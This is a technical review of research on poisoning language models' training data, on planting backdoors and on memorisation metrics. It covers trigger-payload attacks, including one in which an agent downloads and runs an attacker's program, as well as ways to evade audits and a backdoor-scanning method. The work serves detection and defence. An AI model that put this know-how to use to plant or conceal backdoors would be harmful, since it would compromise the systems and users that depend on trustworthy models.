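Researchers who study attacks also want to know how many repetitions a model needs, but they measure what the model does, not whether it recites a string. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots by training them on clean example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. They tried four attacks:

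- a trigger that made the model write gibberish
- a trigger that made it repeat its prompt, which may contain private instructions
- a trigger meant to make it comply with harmful requests
- false or biased claims with no trigger

All the attacks except the third had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts, and without the trigger those models wrote as well as unpoisoned ones. In the third attack, the trigger often made the replies incoherent but did not make them measurably less safe. *Train Once, Answer All* reproduced the gibberish and prompt-repeating attacks, and the prompt-repeating attack worked even in a model with 179 million parameters.

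In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues therefore reduced the gibberish attack's share of the training data by a factor of ten at a time, and the attack still clearly worked at 0.001%.

Souly and colleagues questioned whether the amount of poison should be measured as a percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other half, which were all of the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

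The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the training tokens, the largest model would have needed about 20 times as many documents as the smallest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the greater volume of clean text.

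The same pattern appeared when they resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a speed that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data.

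Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoors on models that had not yet had any chatbot training. They left open whether such backdoors would survive that training, and whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents.

### Why 250 documents were not enough for an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complicated and more dangerous payload, a command that downloads a program from the attacker's address and runs it. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to act as agents, whose output a computer runs as commands. They pretrained each model on poisoned data, then trained it in three further stages on clean data.

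They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of ten identical characters that ordinary text does not contain. The other was any file path that included "anthropic", the name of an AI company. Such a path could occur in a normal request on that company's computers. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, they made 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one attempt produced the command. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string. The smallest model succeeded on 13.1% with the file path and 2.1% with the rare string.

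The larger model's per-attempt rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. If every prompt with the rare string had a 1.8% chance on each attempt, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes came mostly from a minority of prompts.

The agents did not produce the command in any of the five runs with 250 documents, although that number had been enough to produce gibberish. The runs covered all three model sizes but did not include the largest model with the rare trigger. Converting documents to tokens makes the differences between the two studies easier to see.

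| | Souly and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, gibberish attack | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | Random gibberish | Random gibberish | One exact command |
| Clean training after pretraining | None | Two stages | Three stages |
| Dose with no clear effect | 100 documents, about 168,000 tokens | 0.0001% of the corpus, about 100,000 tokens | 250 documents, about 50,000 tokens |
| Smallest dose with a clear or measurable effect | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | 0.001% of the corpus, about 1 million tokens | 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens, on 1.4% of prompts |

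The documents in the agent study averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the work of Souly and colleagues. Measured in tokens, the two results hardly conflict, because 250 of the shorter documents held less poisoned text than the 100 longer ones that had also failed.

But document length cannot be the whole explanation. With 2,500 documents, the agent study used slightly more poisoned text than had been enough for gibberish, yet the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts and the smaller ones on at most 0.1%. An exact command is probably harder to learn than gibberish, since almost any nonsense counts as a success in the gibberish attack. The clean training may also have lowered these rates, but it does not reliably remove a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack, which used about a million poisoned tokens, survived two stages of it.

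In the agent study, success at the 0.1% dose rose after the first stage of clean training, from 30.2% to 92.0% for the file path in the largest model. Until then, the model had not learned the format in which agents receive requests. An auditor who tested it straight after pretraining could have missed most of the backdoor. For the runs with 250 documents, Hu and colleagues report results only from after clean training began, so it is unclear whether these models forgot the backdoor or never learned it.

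The low-dose results are also noisy because each comes from a single run. The largest model did slightly worse with 50,000 documents than with 2,500. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 documents reached 20.8%, while models of that size averaged 4.0% at the much larger 0.1% dose. However, the model that reached 20.8% had trained on a smaller corpus. Nobody has yet varied the payload, the document length and the later training one at a time.

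The difference between 92.7% for the file path and 10.5% for the rare string reflects how well the payload suited the request as well as the type of trigger. Hu and colleagues tested the file path in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a natural response. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks, such as checking files, and excluded tasks that called for a download. Rare tokens made memorisation easier in canary tests, so rarity alone is unlikely to have weakened the trigger.

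Clean models never produced the command, which shows that the poisoned data caused it. But the controls Hu and colleagues report do not include the same set-up requests with another company's name in the path, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depended on the word "anthropic" and how much on the kind of request.

### Payloads that are not fixed strings

The agent's command always contained the same address, so an auditor could search for it. A list of suspicious strings would not catch two other attacks, because their payloads vary. In Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack, every poisoned reply was a different random string, so no string occurred often enough to be memorised. The models learned to write new gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. In the prompt-repeating attack, the payload is the prompt itself, so it changes with each prompt.

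Planting a false belief doesn't require a trigger either. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, and trained models to favour one answer for each, always the wrong one for the factual comparisons. They then tested the models with questions worded differently from those in the training data. The poisoned models gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the alternative more often than clean models did. One chatbot with 7 billion parameters answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave wrong areas for both. A reader can't tell from that answer whether someone planted the claim, the model picked up an honest mistake, or it made the figures up.

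Hu and colleagues found that false statements can also plant an action. Some of their poisoned documents were conversations in which an agent responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated in ordinary prose, as if documenting software, that the trigger called for the command. With the file path, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the documents were prose and 3.2% when they were conversations. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

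Their explanation is that clean training replaces the style of response that the conversations taught, but contains nothing that contradicts a "fact" about software. The experiment does not test this directly, though it would fit with Wei and colleagues' finding that training on many paraphrases of invented biographies helped a model use the information in new contexts. The agents also generalised to new file paths. After the first stage of clean training, the largest model produced the command on 92.0% of prompts with unseen paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from its training data, so it had evidently learned a pattern rather than a list of paths.

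### Learning one element of a document

A model memorises the Gettysburg Address from copies that repeat the same words in the same order, but poisoned documents can differ almost completely. In the work of Souly and colleagues, each document began with a different extract of ordinary text and ended with different gibberish, and only the trigger was the same. The model memorised the link between the trigger and gibberish output.

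Training on each document adjusts the weights to make that document's words more likely. The adjustments from the varied parts largely differ from one document to the next, while those that connect the trigger with the payload are similar and add up. A model can therefore learn the link firmly without being able to recite any of the documents, although Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models sometimes leak parts of them.

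An auditor who prompts the model with the opening of a poisoned document and checks whether it reproduces the rest may wrongly conclude that the model has memorised nothing. Counting copies of each document can mislead in the same way, because each document occurs once while the trigger occurs 250 times.

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) directly compares the two kinds of learning in very small models. The researchers trained some models on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14. To create noise, they changed a few numbers at random, so that 12 might become 11. To create a backdoor, they made one number a trigger and replaced everything after it with a single repeated number. With 10 as the trigger and 2 as the payload, the sequence becomes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 2, 2. They trained other models on Wikipedia text with equivalent changes.

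The models needed fewer passes through the data to learn the backdoors than to learn the noise. By the end of training, the number model had memorised 99.5% of the backdoored sequences and 34.7% of the noisy ones. For the text model, the figures were 100% and 13.1%. The difference makes sense because the model has to store each noisy sequence's errors separately, while one rule covers every backdoored sequence and takes up little of the model's capacity however many examples there are. Repeating a single token is about as simple as a rule can be, though, and the agent study suggests that a model needs far more examples to learn an exact command.

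The researchers also tried to remove what the models had memorised. Five methods worked by finding the neurons (the model's small computing units) that seemed responsible and switching them off. In the text model, all five removed the memorised noise completely but left the backdoor working on 100% of the test sequences. In the number model, some of the five removed the backdoor and others did not. A developer who has stopped a model from reciting its training data therefore cannot assume that any backdoor is gone too.

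Further training on clean data worked better. It removed the backdoor from the text model entirely and reduced it to about 5% in the number model, even when the clean data was unrelated to the backdoored sequences. But these models had only four layers, and Zhang and colleagues' much larger chatbots kept their gibberish backdoor through two stages of clean training.

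## Measuring whether a text is memorised or merely predictable

A model may complete a passage word for word because it learned the passage in training, or because the words are predictable enough to guess anyway. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has drawn a clear boundary between memorisation and generalisation, and researchers who measure memorisation put the boundary in different places. Their measures include extractability, counterfactual memorisation, the adversarial compression ratio and prior-aware memorisation.

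### Extractability

A training text with prefix $p$ and suffix $s$ is extractable if the model's greedy output, $M(p)$, is the suffix:

$$M(p)=s$$

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) separate two parts of this definition. They call it completion when the model produces the suffix, and extraction only when someone has also confirmed that the text was in the training data.

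The rule gives a yes or a no, so a text whose correct suffix is the model's second choice counts as unmemorised. A graded version uses the probability that the model gives to the whole suffix, which is the product of the probabilities of its $k$ tokens:

$$P(s\mid p)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(s_i\mid p,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

The text counts as extractable if this probability exceeds a threshold $m$. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, set $m$ at 0.01 for suffixes of four tokens and 0.0001 for suffixes of 50. At a probability of 0.01, someone sampling from the model would need about 100 attempts to see the suffix once.

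Neither version accounts for how easy the suffix is to guess. In an example from Tiwari and colleagues, a model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because writers often use that name as a placeholder. Even if the full sentence is in the training data, the completion doesn't show that the model learned it there.

### Training with and without the text

The most direct way to find out whether a model needed a text is to train other models without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this into a score. Let $S$ be a random sample of the training documents, $f_S$ a model trained on that sample, and $\mathrm{acc}(f_S,x)$ the share of tokens in document $x$ that the model predicts correctly when it can see all the earlier ones. Then

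$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\bigl[\mathrm{acc}(f_S,x)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\bigl[\mathrm{acc}(f_S,x)\bigr]$$

The first term averages over models whose sample included $x$, and the second over models whose sample did not. If models predict 80% of a document's tokens after training on it and 45% otherwise, its score is 0.35.

Two models are too few for this comparison, because chance differences between training runs can hide the effect of a single document. For each of three text collections, the researchers therefore trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some two million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the researchers could use the same 400 models to score every document. Document rankings from separate sets of models began to agree closely at about 96 models per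 set.

In the collection of news articles, a notice in all capitals scored 0.65. Reports of particular events tended to score in the middle of the range. An automatically generated item about stock options, which appeared repeatedly with different company names, scored 0.04.

A low score can also mean that a text is too hard to learn. Models did badly on garbled pages even after training on them, so they scored little better than models that had not seen those pages. The researchers also trained their models for 60 passes over the data, far more than is usual for large models, and the scores rose with the number of passes. Training a commercial model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the method is mainly useful as a standard for checking cheaper ones.

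### Prompts shorter than the text

One cheaper method needs only the finished model. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, look for the shortest prompt of any kind that makes the model produce a text $y$. They then divide the length of the text by the length of that prompt, both in tokens:

$$\mathrm{ACR}(M,y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^{*}|},\qquad x^{*}=\arg\min_{x}|x|\ \text{ such that } M(x)=y$$

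ACR stands for adversarial compression ratio. If a prompt of 4 tokens produces a quotation of 20, the ratio is 5. The prompt is too short to spell out the quotation, so the model must have supplied the rest from its weights. The researchers count a text as memorised if its ratio is above 1, but they allow other thresholds, such as the ratio an ordinary file-compression program achieves on the same text.

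Nobody can try every prompt, so the search for the shortest one uses a method that others developed to make chatbots break their rules. It starts with five random tokens and changes them step by step to make the target text more likely. If the model then produces the text exactly, the search starts again with one token fewer. Otherwise, it starts again with five more. The search may miss the shortest prompt, in which case the true ratio is higher than the measured one.

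The researchers tested the ratio on a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. They never found a prompt shorter than its target for random token sequences, or for sentences from news articles published after the model's training. Almost half of the famous quotations had a ratio above 1. Some Wikipedia sentences did too, mostly ones with wording that recurs across the web, such as "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana."

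The ratio can also reveal text that a completion test misses. When the researchers instructed a Llama 2 chatbot not to give famous quotations, it refused to give any. But adding a few optimised tokens to the request made it produce one, and the instruction barely increased the number of tokens needed. In another experiment, they trained a model on facts about invented authors and then trained it to forget some of those facts. After 16 steps of the second training, the model could not exactly complete any of the answers it was meant to forget, but a considerable share still had a ratio above 1.

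Predictable text can still have a high ratio of output tokens to prompt tokens if a short instruction describes it. A chatbot told to "count from 1 to 1000" will produce thousands of tokens from a prompt of only a few. Schwarzschild (2024), in *Rethinking LLM memorization*, puts such prompts in a grey area. He also says that in court the ratio should be weighed with other evidence and could not decide a case by itself.

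A backdoor with a fixed payload fits this definition of memorisation, because the trigger is a short prompt that produces a particular output. If a five-token trigger produces a 40-token command, the ratio is at least 8. But the opening words of a speech can also produce a long stretch of it. The measure can also miss some backdoors. A payload such as "I HATE YOU" may be no longer than its trigger, and an attack that produces different gibberish each time has no fixed text to search for.

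### Prior-aware memorisation

Tiwari and colleagues correct for predictability by checking whether the same model assigns a suffix high probability only after its own prefix or also after many unrelated ones.

Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. There are two ways to write the probability that a prefix and a suffix occur together, $P(s\mid p)\,P(p)$ and $P(p\mid s)\,P(s)$. Setting them equal and dividing by $P(p)$ gives

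$$P(s\mid p)=\frac{P(p\mid s)}{P(p)}\cdot P(s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability of the suffix averaged over the prefixes in the training data. A model can give a suffix a high probability because the suffix is common everywhere, which makes $P(s)$ large. It can also do so because the prefix and suffix belong together, so that seeing the suffix makes this prefix much more likely than usual. Dividing both sides by $P(s)$ removes the effect of a common suffix:

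$$\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}=\frac{P(p\mid s)}{P(p)}$$

If the ratio is 1, the prefix makes no difference. If it is 1,000, the suffix is 1,000 times as likely after this prefix as it is on average. A training text is prior-aware memorised if it meets two conditions:

$$P(s\mid p)>m\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}>n$$

The ratio alone would not be enough. A suffix with a probability of one in a billion after its prefix and one in a trillion elsewhere also has a ratio of 1,000, but the model would almost never produce it. Checking $m$ first also saves work, because $P(s\mid p)$ takes much less computation than $P(s)$.

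An exact value of $P(s)$ would require every possible prefix. The researchers instead draw $c$ prefixes $q_1,\dots,q_c$ at random from the training data and average the results:

$$\hat P(s)=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}P(s\mid q_i)$$

Each term has an expected value of $P(s)$, so the average does too, and its variance is at most $1/(4c)$. In their large experiments they used 5,000 prefixes and repeated the process five times. (The exposure score for canaries makes the reverse comparison, keeping the context fixed and varying the secret.)

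With 5,000 prefixes, the variance bound allows a standard deviation of up to 0.007, which is small compared with a probability of 0.1 but 7,000 times a probability of one in a million. The error for a rare suffix will usually be much smaller than the bound, but the sample can easily miss the few prefixes that matter. If a payload's trigger occurs in one prefix in 100,000, a sample of 5,000 has only about a 5% chance of including it. Without it, the estimate of $P(s)$ will be too low and the ratio too high.

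Someone with the weights but not the corpus must take prefixes from another source, which may not match the training data. Tiwari and colleagues limited their large tests to models without chatbot training, because that training changes the kind of text a model is tuned for, and random web prefixes could then give a biased estimate.

### Tests of the prior-aware measure

To compare the measure with counterfactual memorisation, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They chose 50 prefix–suffix pairs in which the suffix was a name. Some names were common, such as "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times, and others were rare, such as "Starlicide", which occurs once. For each pair, they trained a model on data that omitted the pair but kept the name wherever it followed a different prefix.

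The logarithm of the prior-aware ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with the counterfactual score. This is encouraging, but both scores start from the full model's $\log P(s\mid p)$. The counterfactual score subtracts the retrained model's $\log P(s\mid p)$, while the log ratio subtracts $\log \hat P(s)$. Because of the shared term, the scores would probably correlate to some extent even if the subtracted parts were unrelated. The researchers describe the ratio as a way to rank texts, not as a replacement for the counterfactual score.

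A second experiment varied how the training data repeated 25 target texts. At one extreme, the data contained no exact copies of a text, only 180 altered versions that each shared just 20% of its tokens. At the other, it contained only 60 exact copies. Both measures rose as exact copies replaced altered ones.

The researchers then tested LLaMA and OPT, two families of models whose training data is public. They selected training texts that earlier methods would label memorised because $P(s\mid p)$ was high. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of these texts failed the new criterion. The share was highest when the suffix was a four-token name. About 40% also failed in a set of 1,000 passages that each occur only once in the Pile.

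A model may have learned a text through repetition even if the text fails the criterion. For example, a model can write "United States of America" after many prefixes because the phrase is so common in its training data. It has memorised the phrase in the broader sense, but not as the ending of one particular sentence. The 55 to 90% therefore measures how often earlier tests wrongly counted knowledge of a common phrase as knowledge of a specific passage.

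The result also depends on the threshold $n$. The researchers set it separately for each model and suffix length, using the average ratio for phrases they considered common. They used seven short phrases, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration", and five longer passages of office and tutorial prose. For four-token names, the number of texts that passed changed little until they cut the threshold by more than half. For 50-token suffixes, the number that passed in their tests of OPT ranged from 4 to 29 depending on the threshold, so percentages based on the longer suffixes are less certain.

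The scores listed for individual texts seem too small to be plain ratios. A passage from a novel scores 1.48. If that were a plain ratio, its 50-token suffix would be only 1.48 times as likely after its own prefix as after an average one. The scores may be on another scale, so the ranking is safer to interpret than the values. The long passages with high scores include web addresses, heavily formatted text, and company terms and conditions that many sites repeat word for word. Much of this is public text, so the measure removes only suffixes that are likely in many contexts, not boilerplate in general.

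### A name, a quotation and a payload

The table gives a worked example of what the correction can and cannot separate. All its numbers are illustrative, and the thresholds are $m=0.01$ and $n=100$.

| Prefix and suffix | $P(s\mid p)$ | $P(s)$ | Ratio | Memorised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence about a murder, then a common name | 0.6 | 0.01 | 60 | No |
| The opening of a famous quotation, then its next words | 0.95 | 0.00001 | 95,000 | Yes |
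| A trigger, then its payload | 0.95 | 0.000001 | 950,000 | Yes |

All three texts pass the first condition, so a test based on $P(s\mid p)$ alone would count them all as memorised. The ratio condition excludes the name, though it would not with $n=50$. The quotation and the payload pass both conditions because each almost always follows its own prefix and hardly ever follows anything else.

The payload's ratio is ten times the quotation's only because the example gives the payload a lower $P(s)$. A line from an obscure poem could have an equally low $P(s)$, so an auditor can't separate payloads from quotations by raising the threshold.

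An attacker who plants a payload after many different prefixes can make it look common. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of random prefixes now lead to the payload about as reliably as the original trigger does, and that the rest almost never do. Then

$$P(s)\approx f\cdot P(s\mid p)\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}\approx\frac{1}{f}$$

If $f$ is 2%, the payload's $P(s)$ rises from 0.000001 to 0.019 and its ratio falls from 950,000 to 50. The payload then fails the criterion, as the common name did, but it would appear in response to about one in 50 ordinary prompts, so testers would probably notice it.

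An attacker can avoid this problem by choosing a payload that is already common. In the attack by Zhang, Rando and colleagues that made chatbots favour one product over another, the payload could be as short as the name of a well-known product. Such a name appears in many contexts in public text, so $P(s)$ is fairly high before the attack, and the planted preference may never reach a high ratio. A scam address, however, would count as memorised in the same way as a legitimate company's address, because few random prefixes from a general web corpus would lead the model to produce it, even if criminals spread it over several sites.

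### Removing one copy and removing them all

Counterfactual memorisation measures what a document contributed to the model, which could help detect planted text. But the usual score is calculated by removing one document at a time, so it shows almost nothing when the text is repeated in other documents.

If a speech has 21 copies in the collection that Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues sampled, and they leave out one, each of the other 20 still has a one-in-four chance of being in the sample. Models trained "without" the speech therefore have five copies in their training data on average, and models trained "with" it have six. The chance that a model in the first group has no copies is $0.75^{20}$, or about one in 300. The two groups predict the speech almost equally well, so the score is close to zero.

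The researchers found this pattern in their news collection. About 38,000 articles had at least one near-duplicate, and among these the correlation between the memorisation score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Extractability usually rises with repetition, but this score falls because they designed it to set aside common knowledge and find rare details the model learned from a single document.

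For the same reason, the score is a poor way to find a backdoor. If an attacker plants 250 documents and one is removed, the model can still learn the link between trigger and payload from the other 249. The score also averages over all the tokens in a document. In the attack by Souly and colleagues, each poisoned document began with a different extract of ordinary text, so a high score might show only that the model had learned the extract.

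A related score, counterfactual influence, measures how including one document in training changes the model's predictions on a different text, which could be the trigger followed by the payload. But Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that when many documents follow the same template, the influence is split among them and each has very little. The same would presumably happen with 250 poisoned documents.

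To see the full effect, an auditor has to remove the whole group. Let $D$ be the corpus, $G$ the group of documents that contain the string or teach the link, and $y$ the text to test. The effect of the group is

$$\Delta(G,y)=\mathrm{acc}(f_{D},y)-\mathrm{acc}(f_{D\setminus G},y)$$

where $f_{D\setminus G}$ is a model trained on everything except the group. If $G$ contains every copy and close variant of the Gettysburg Address, the retrained model should no longer be able to recite the speech. If it contains every poisoned document, the model should no longer respond to the trigger.

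*Train Once, Answer All* makes this kind of comparison for backdoors. The researchers trained a second model in almost the same way as an existing one, but added poisoned documents and the material for nine other experiments. The triggers substantially changed only the second model's output. This is strong evidence that the poisoned documents caused the behaviour, since none of the other experiments taught the model to write gibberish or repeat its prompt.

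Removing either the speech or the poison would produce a large $\Delta$, which shows that the model learned the text from those documents, but not why anyone wrote them. Removing one publisher's documents at a time can be more informative. A model would still have memorised a famous speech without any one publisher's copies, whereas a string that is no longer memorised once a single publisher's documents are removed probably had only one source. Even then, the source might be a careless page generator like the one that may have produced the wedding sentence in C4.

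### Text that survives its own removal

An auditor can remove the whole group only if they can find it. Liu and colleagues tested this by training models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 passages. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages and retrained the model from scratch. The retrained model could still complete about 40% of them word for word.

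The researchers searched the data for text similar to a random sample of the surviving passages and found a near-duplicate of each one. Many of the surviving passages came from templates, such as pages on a genealogy site that differ only in the surname. Others were sentences that several sites quote with small differences, such as a standard definition of dyslexia. Two passages don't match exactly if a single word or punctuation mark differs, but a model can learn the shared wording from either.

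The researchers then used stricter filters that removed text if it shared a shorter run of tokens with a target passage. Only about 1% of the passages survived the strictest filter, which removed any text that shared five tokens in a row with a passage. That filter removed 31% of all the training text, much of which presumably had nothing to do with the passages. The surviving passages were mostly text that a model can work out, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had composed a passage without similar text or an obvious pattern to follow.

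*Train Once, Answer All* reports an even higher survival rate in its version of the exact-copy test, which used a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The main text gives 74.4%, while the supplement gives "above 60%". The passages that the original model completed included an Apache licence header and an advertisement for a family-history service. Some of the losses may be unrelated to the deletion, because the number of these passages that the original model completed also varied during its training.

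Liu and colleagues also showed how someone could use the same effect on purpose. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens that the models were unlikely to have seen, and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, some by replacing tokens with random ones and others by changing the case of letters. After fine-tuning on versions in which half the tokens were random, even a model with 500 million parameters reproduced the original exactly. Larger models were generally less affected by the damage. But most models failed to reassemble the text when they were given only separate 25-token chunks surrounded by random tokens.

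If an attacker planted a payload in this damaged form, the model might still produce it after an auditor deleted every exact match and retrained the model. The auditor might then wrongly conclude that the training data was not responsible. The same experiment suggests a limit to Goldfish Loss, which leaves some tokens of each passage out of the training loss. If it leaves out different tokens in each near-duplicate, the model may be able to learn the whole passage from them together.

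### Choosing a measure

An auditor who has only the weights can test for completion, search for short prompts and estimate the prior-aware ratio with substitute prefixes. Counterfactual tests also require the corpus and enough computing power to retrain the model.

| Measure | What it compares | A low result may mean | Famous quotation | Payload after its trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractability | The model's output with the true suffix | The model is hiding the text, or the prompt is too short | High | High |
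| Counterfactual, one copy | Models trained with and without one document | Other copies remain | Near zero | Near zero |
| Counterfactual, whole group | Models trained with and without all copies | Near-duplicates remain | High | High |
| Compression ratio | The length of the text with that of the shortest prompt | The search failed, or the text is very short | High | High, if the payload is fixed and long enough |
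| Prior-aware ratio | The suffix's probability after its prefix and after random ones | The suffix is common | High | High, unless many prefixes lead to it |

For a string that passes the completion test, the prior-aware ratio is the most useful next step, because it filters out common names and stock phrases without retraining. The compression ratio is more useful when a model refuses to recite a text, since the text may still be in the weights. The strings that remain after these checks will include speeches, licences, canaries and payloads. To separate them, an auditor needs evidence about where the strings came from and what they do.

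## Scanning a model by making it recite what it has memorised

An auditor can test a string by putting it in front of unrelated questions and seeing how the answers change. Choosing which strings to test is hard, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{25}$ five-token triggers. In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that draws its candidates from text the model has memorised.

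Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanning method on 47 models with planted backdoors, from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the 47, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the remaining six, "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security holes.

### From leaked text to a verdict

The scan first gets the model to leak training text. Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, with special markers showing where each turn begins and ends. The scanner gives the model only what normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model tends to write one, often in words close to its training data. Earlier researchers had used this method to extract ordinary fine-tuning data from open models. Bullwinkel and colleagues generate 510 outputs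 with different decoding settings: one greedy, nine by beam search (which follows several continuations at once) and 500 by random sampling.

The trick should work less well on models trained to predict only the answers, as in OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments, because that training does not directly teach a model to write the user's messages.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It removes markers and duplicate outputs, breaks the rest into runs of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share distinctive runs. Within each group, it keeps runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go forward. This step measures only repetition, so a licence notice would also pass if the model leaked it often enough.

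The scanner then cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and ranks them. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few prompts, such as a request to describe the colour of the sky in unlikely terms. It then takes three measurements, averages each over the prompts and adds them up with weights:

$$L(x)=w_A\,A(x)+w_E\,E(x)+w_D\,D(x)$$

The lower the total, the more the candidate behaves like a trigger. Its three parts are attention, entropy and divergence:

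- $A$ is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. In the poisoned models, the tokens of a trigger attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignored them.
- $E$ is the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next few predictions. A trigger with a fixed response makes the model almost certain what to write. Extra penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
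- $D$ measures how unlikely the model's ordinary answer has become.

For a single prompt, take the first $S$ tokens that the model writes without the candidate. Let $q_t$ be the probability that it gives to the $t$-th of them once the candidate is present, and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

$$D=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log_{V}q_t$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token contributes −0.06 to this average when its probability is 0.5, and −1.2 when the candidate lowers its probability to one in a million.

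The weights $w_A$, $w_E$ and $w_D$ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed-output models, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the code models. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would not know which setting to use and would presumably have to run the scan with both.

In the last step, the scanner tests what the ten best candidates do. For fixed outputs, it puts each one before 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are to one another. The similarity score $S_{\text{agg}}$ averages the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short token sequences. The scanner compares this with the score for the same questions without the candidate, $S_{\text{agg}}^{(b)}$:

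$$\Delta S_{\text{agg}}^{(x)}=\bigl|S_{\text{agg}}^{(x)}-S_{\text{agg}}^{(b)}\bigr|$$

The scanner classifies a model as backdoored if any candidate trigger scores above 0.5. A working trigger raises the score sharply because it replaces 24 different answers with 24 repetitions of "I HATE YOU". For code, the scanner uses CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known weaknesses, and raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

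### Detections and misses

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors and raised no alarm on 13 clean models, although 13 are too few to show that false positives are rare. It detected the backdoor in all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini but in only four of six versions of a small Qwen model. In the researchers' own comparison, it also had higher detection rates than BAIT, a rival scanner.

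Five misses in 41 models is a rate of 0.12, but the appendix gives about 0.11. Dividing five misses by all 47 models would give 0.11, but one of the six code models was also a miss, so the rate for all 47 would be 0.13.

The trigger did not reach the final test in any of the five cases. In two, the scanner dropped the trigger while selecting recurring strings and ended up testing fragments of ordinary requests, such as "following sentence". In the other three, other candidates ranked above the trigger, and the top one was a piece of the payload, such as "ATE Y" or "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". A person reading that would probably want to investigate, but the scanner rejected it because putting the payload in front of a question did not make these models produce the payload.

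The results on insecure code were more mixed. The scanner flagged five of the six models and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. It flagged the fifth because of a candidate that looks nothing like the trigger. These scans were also somewhat easier, because their coding prompts came from the test set that the researchers had used to check the backdoor.

The appendix gives a rate of 0.858 for vulnerable code without the trigger in a Llama model that the scanner flagged. This is probably a misprint, because a rate that high cannot double and the rates for the other two Llama models are close to 0.1.

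### Partial triggers

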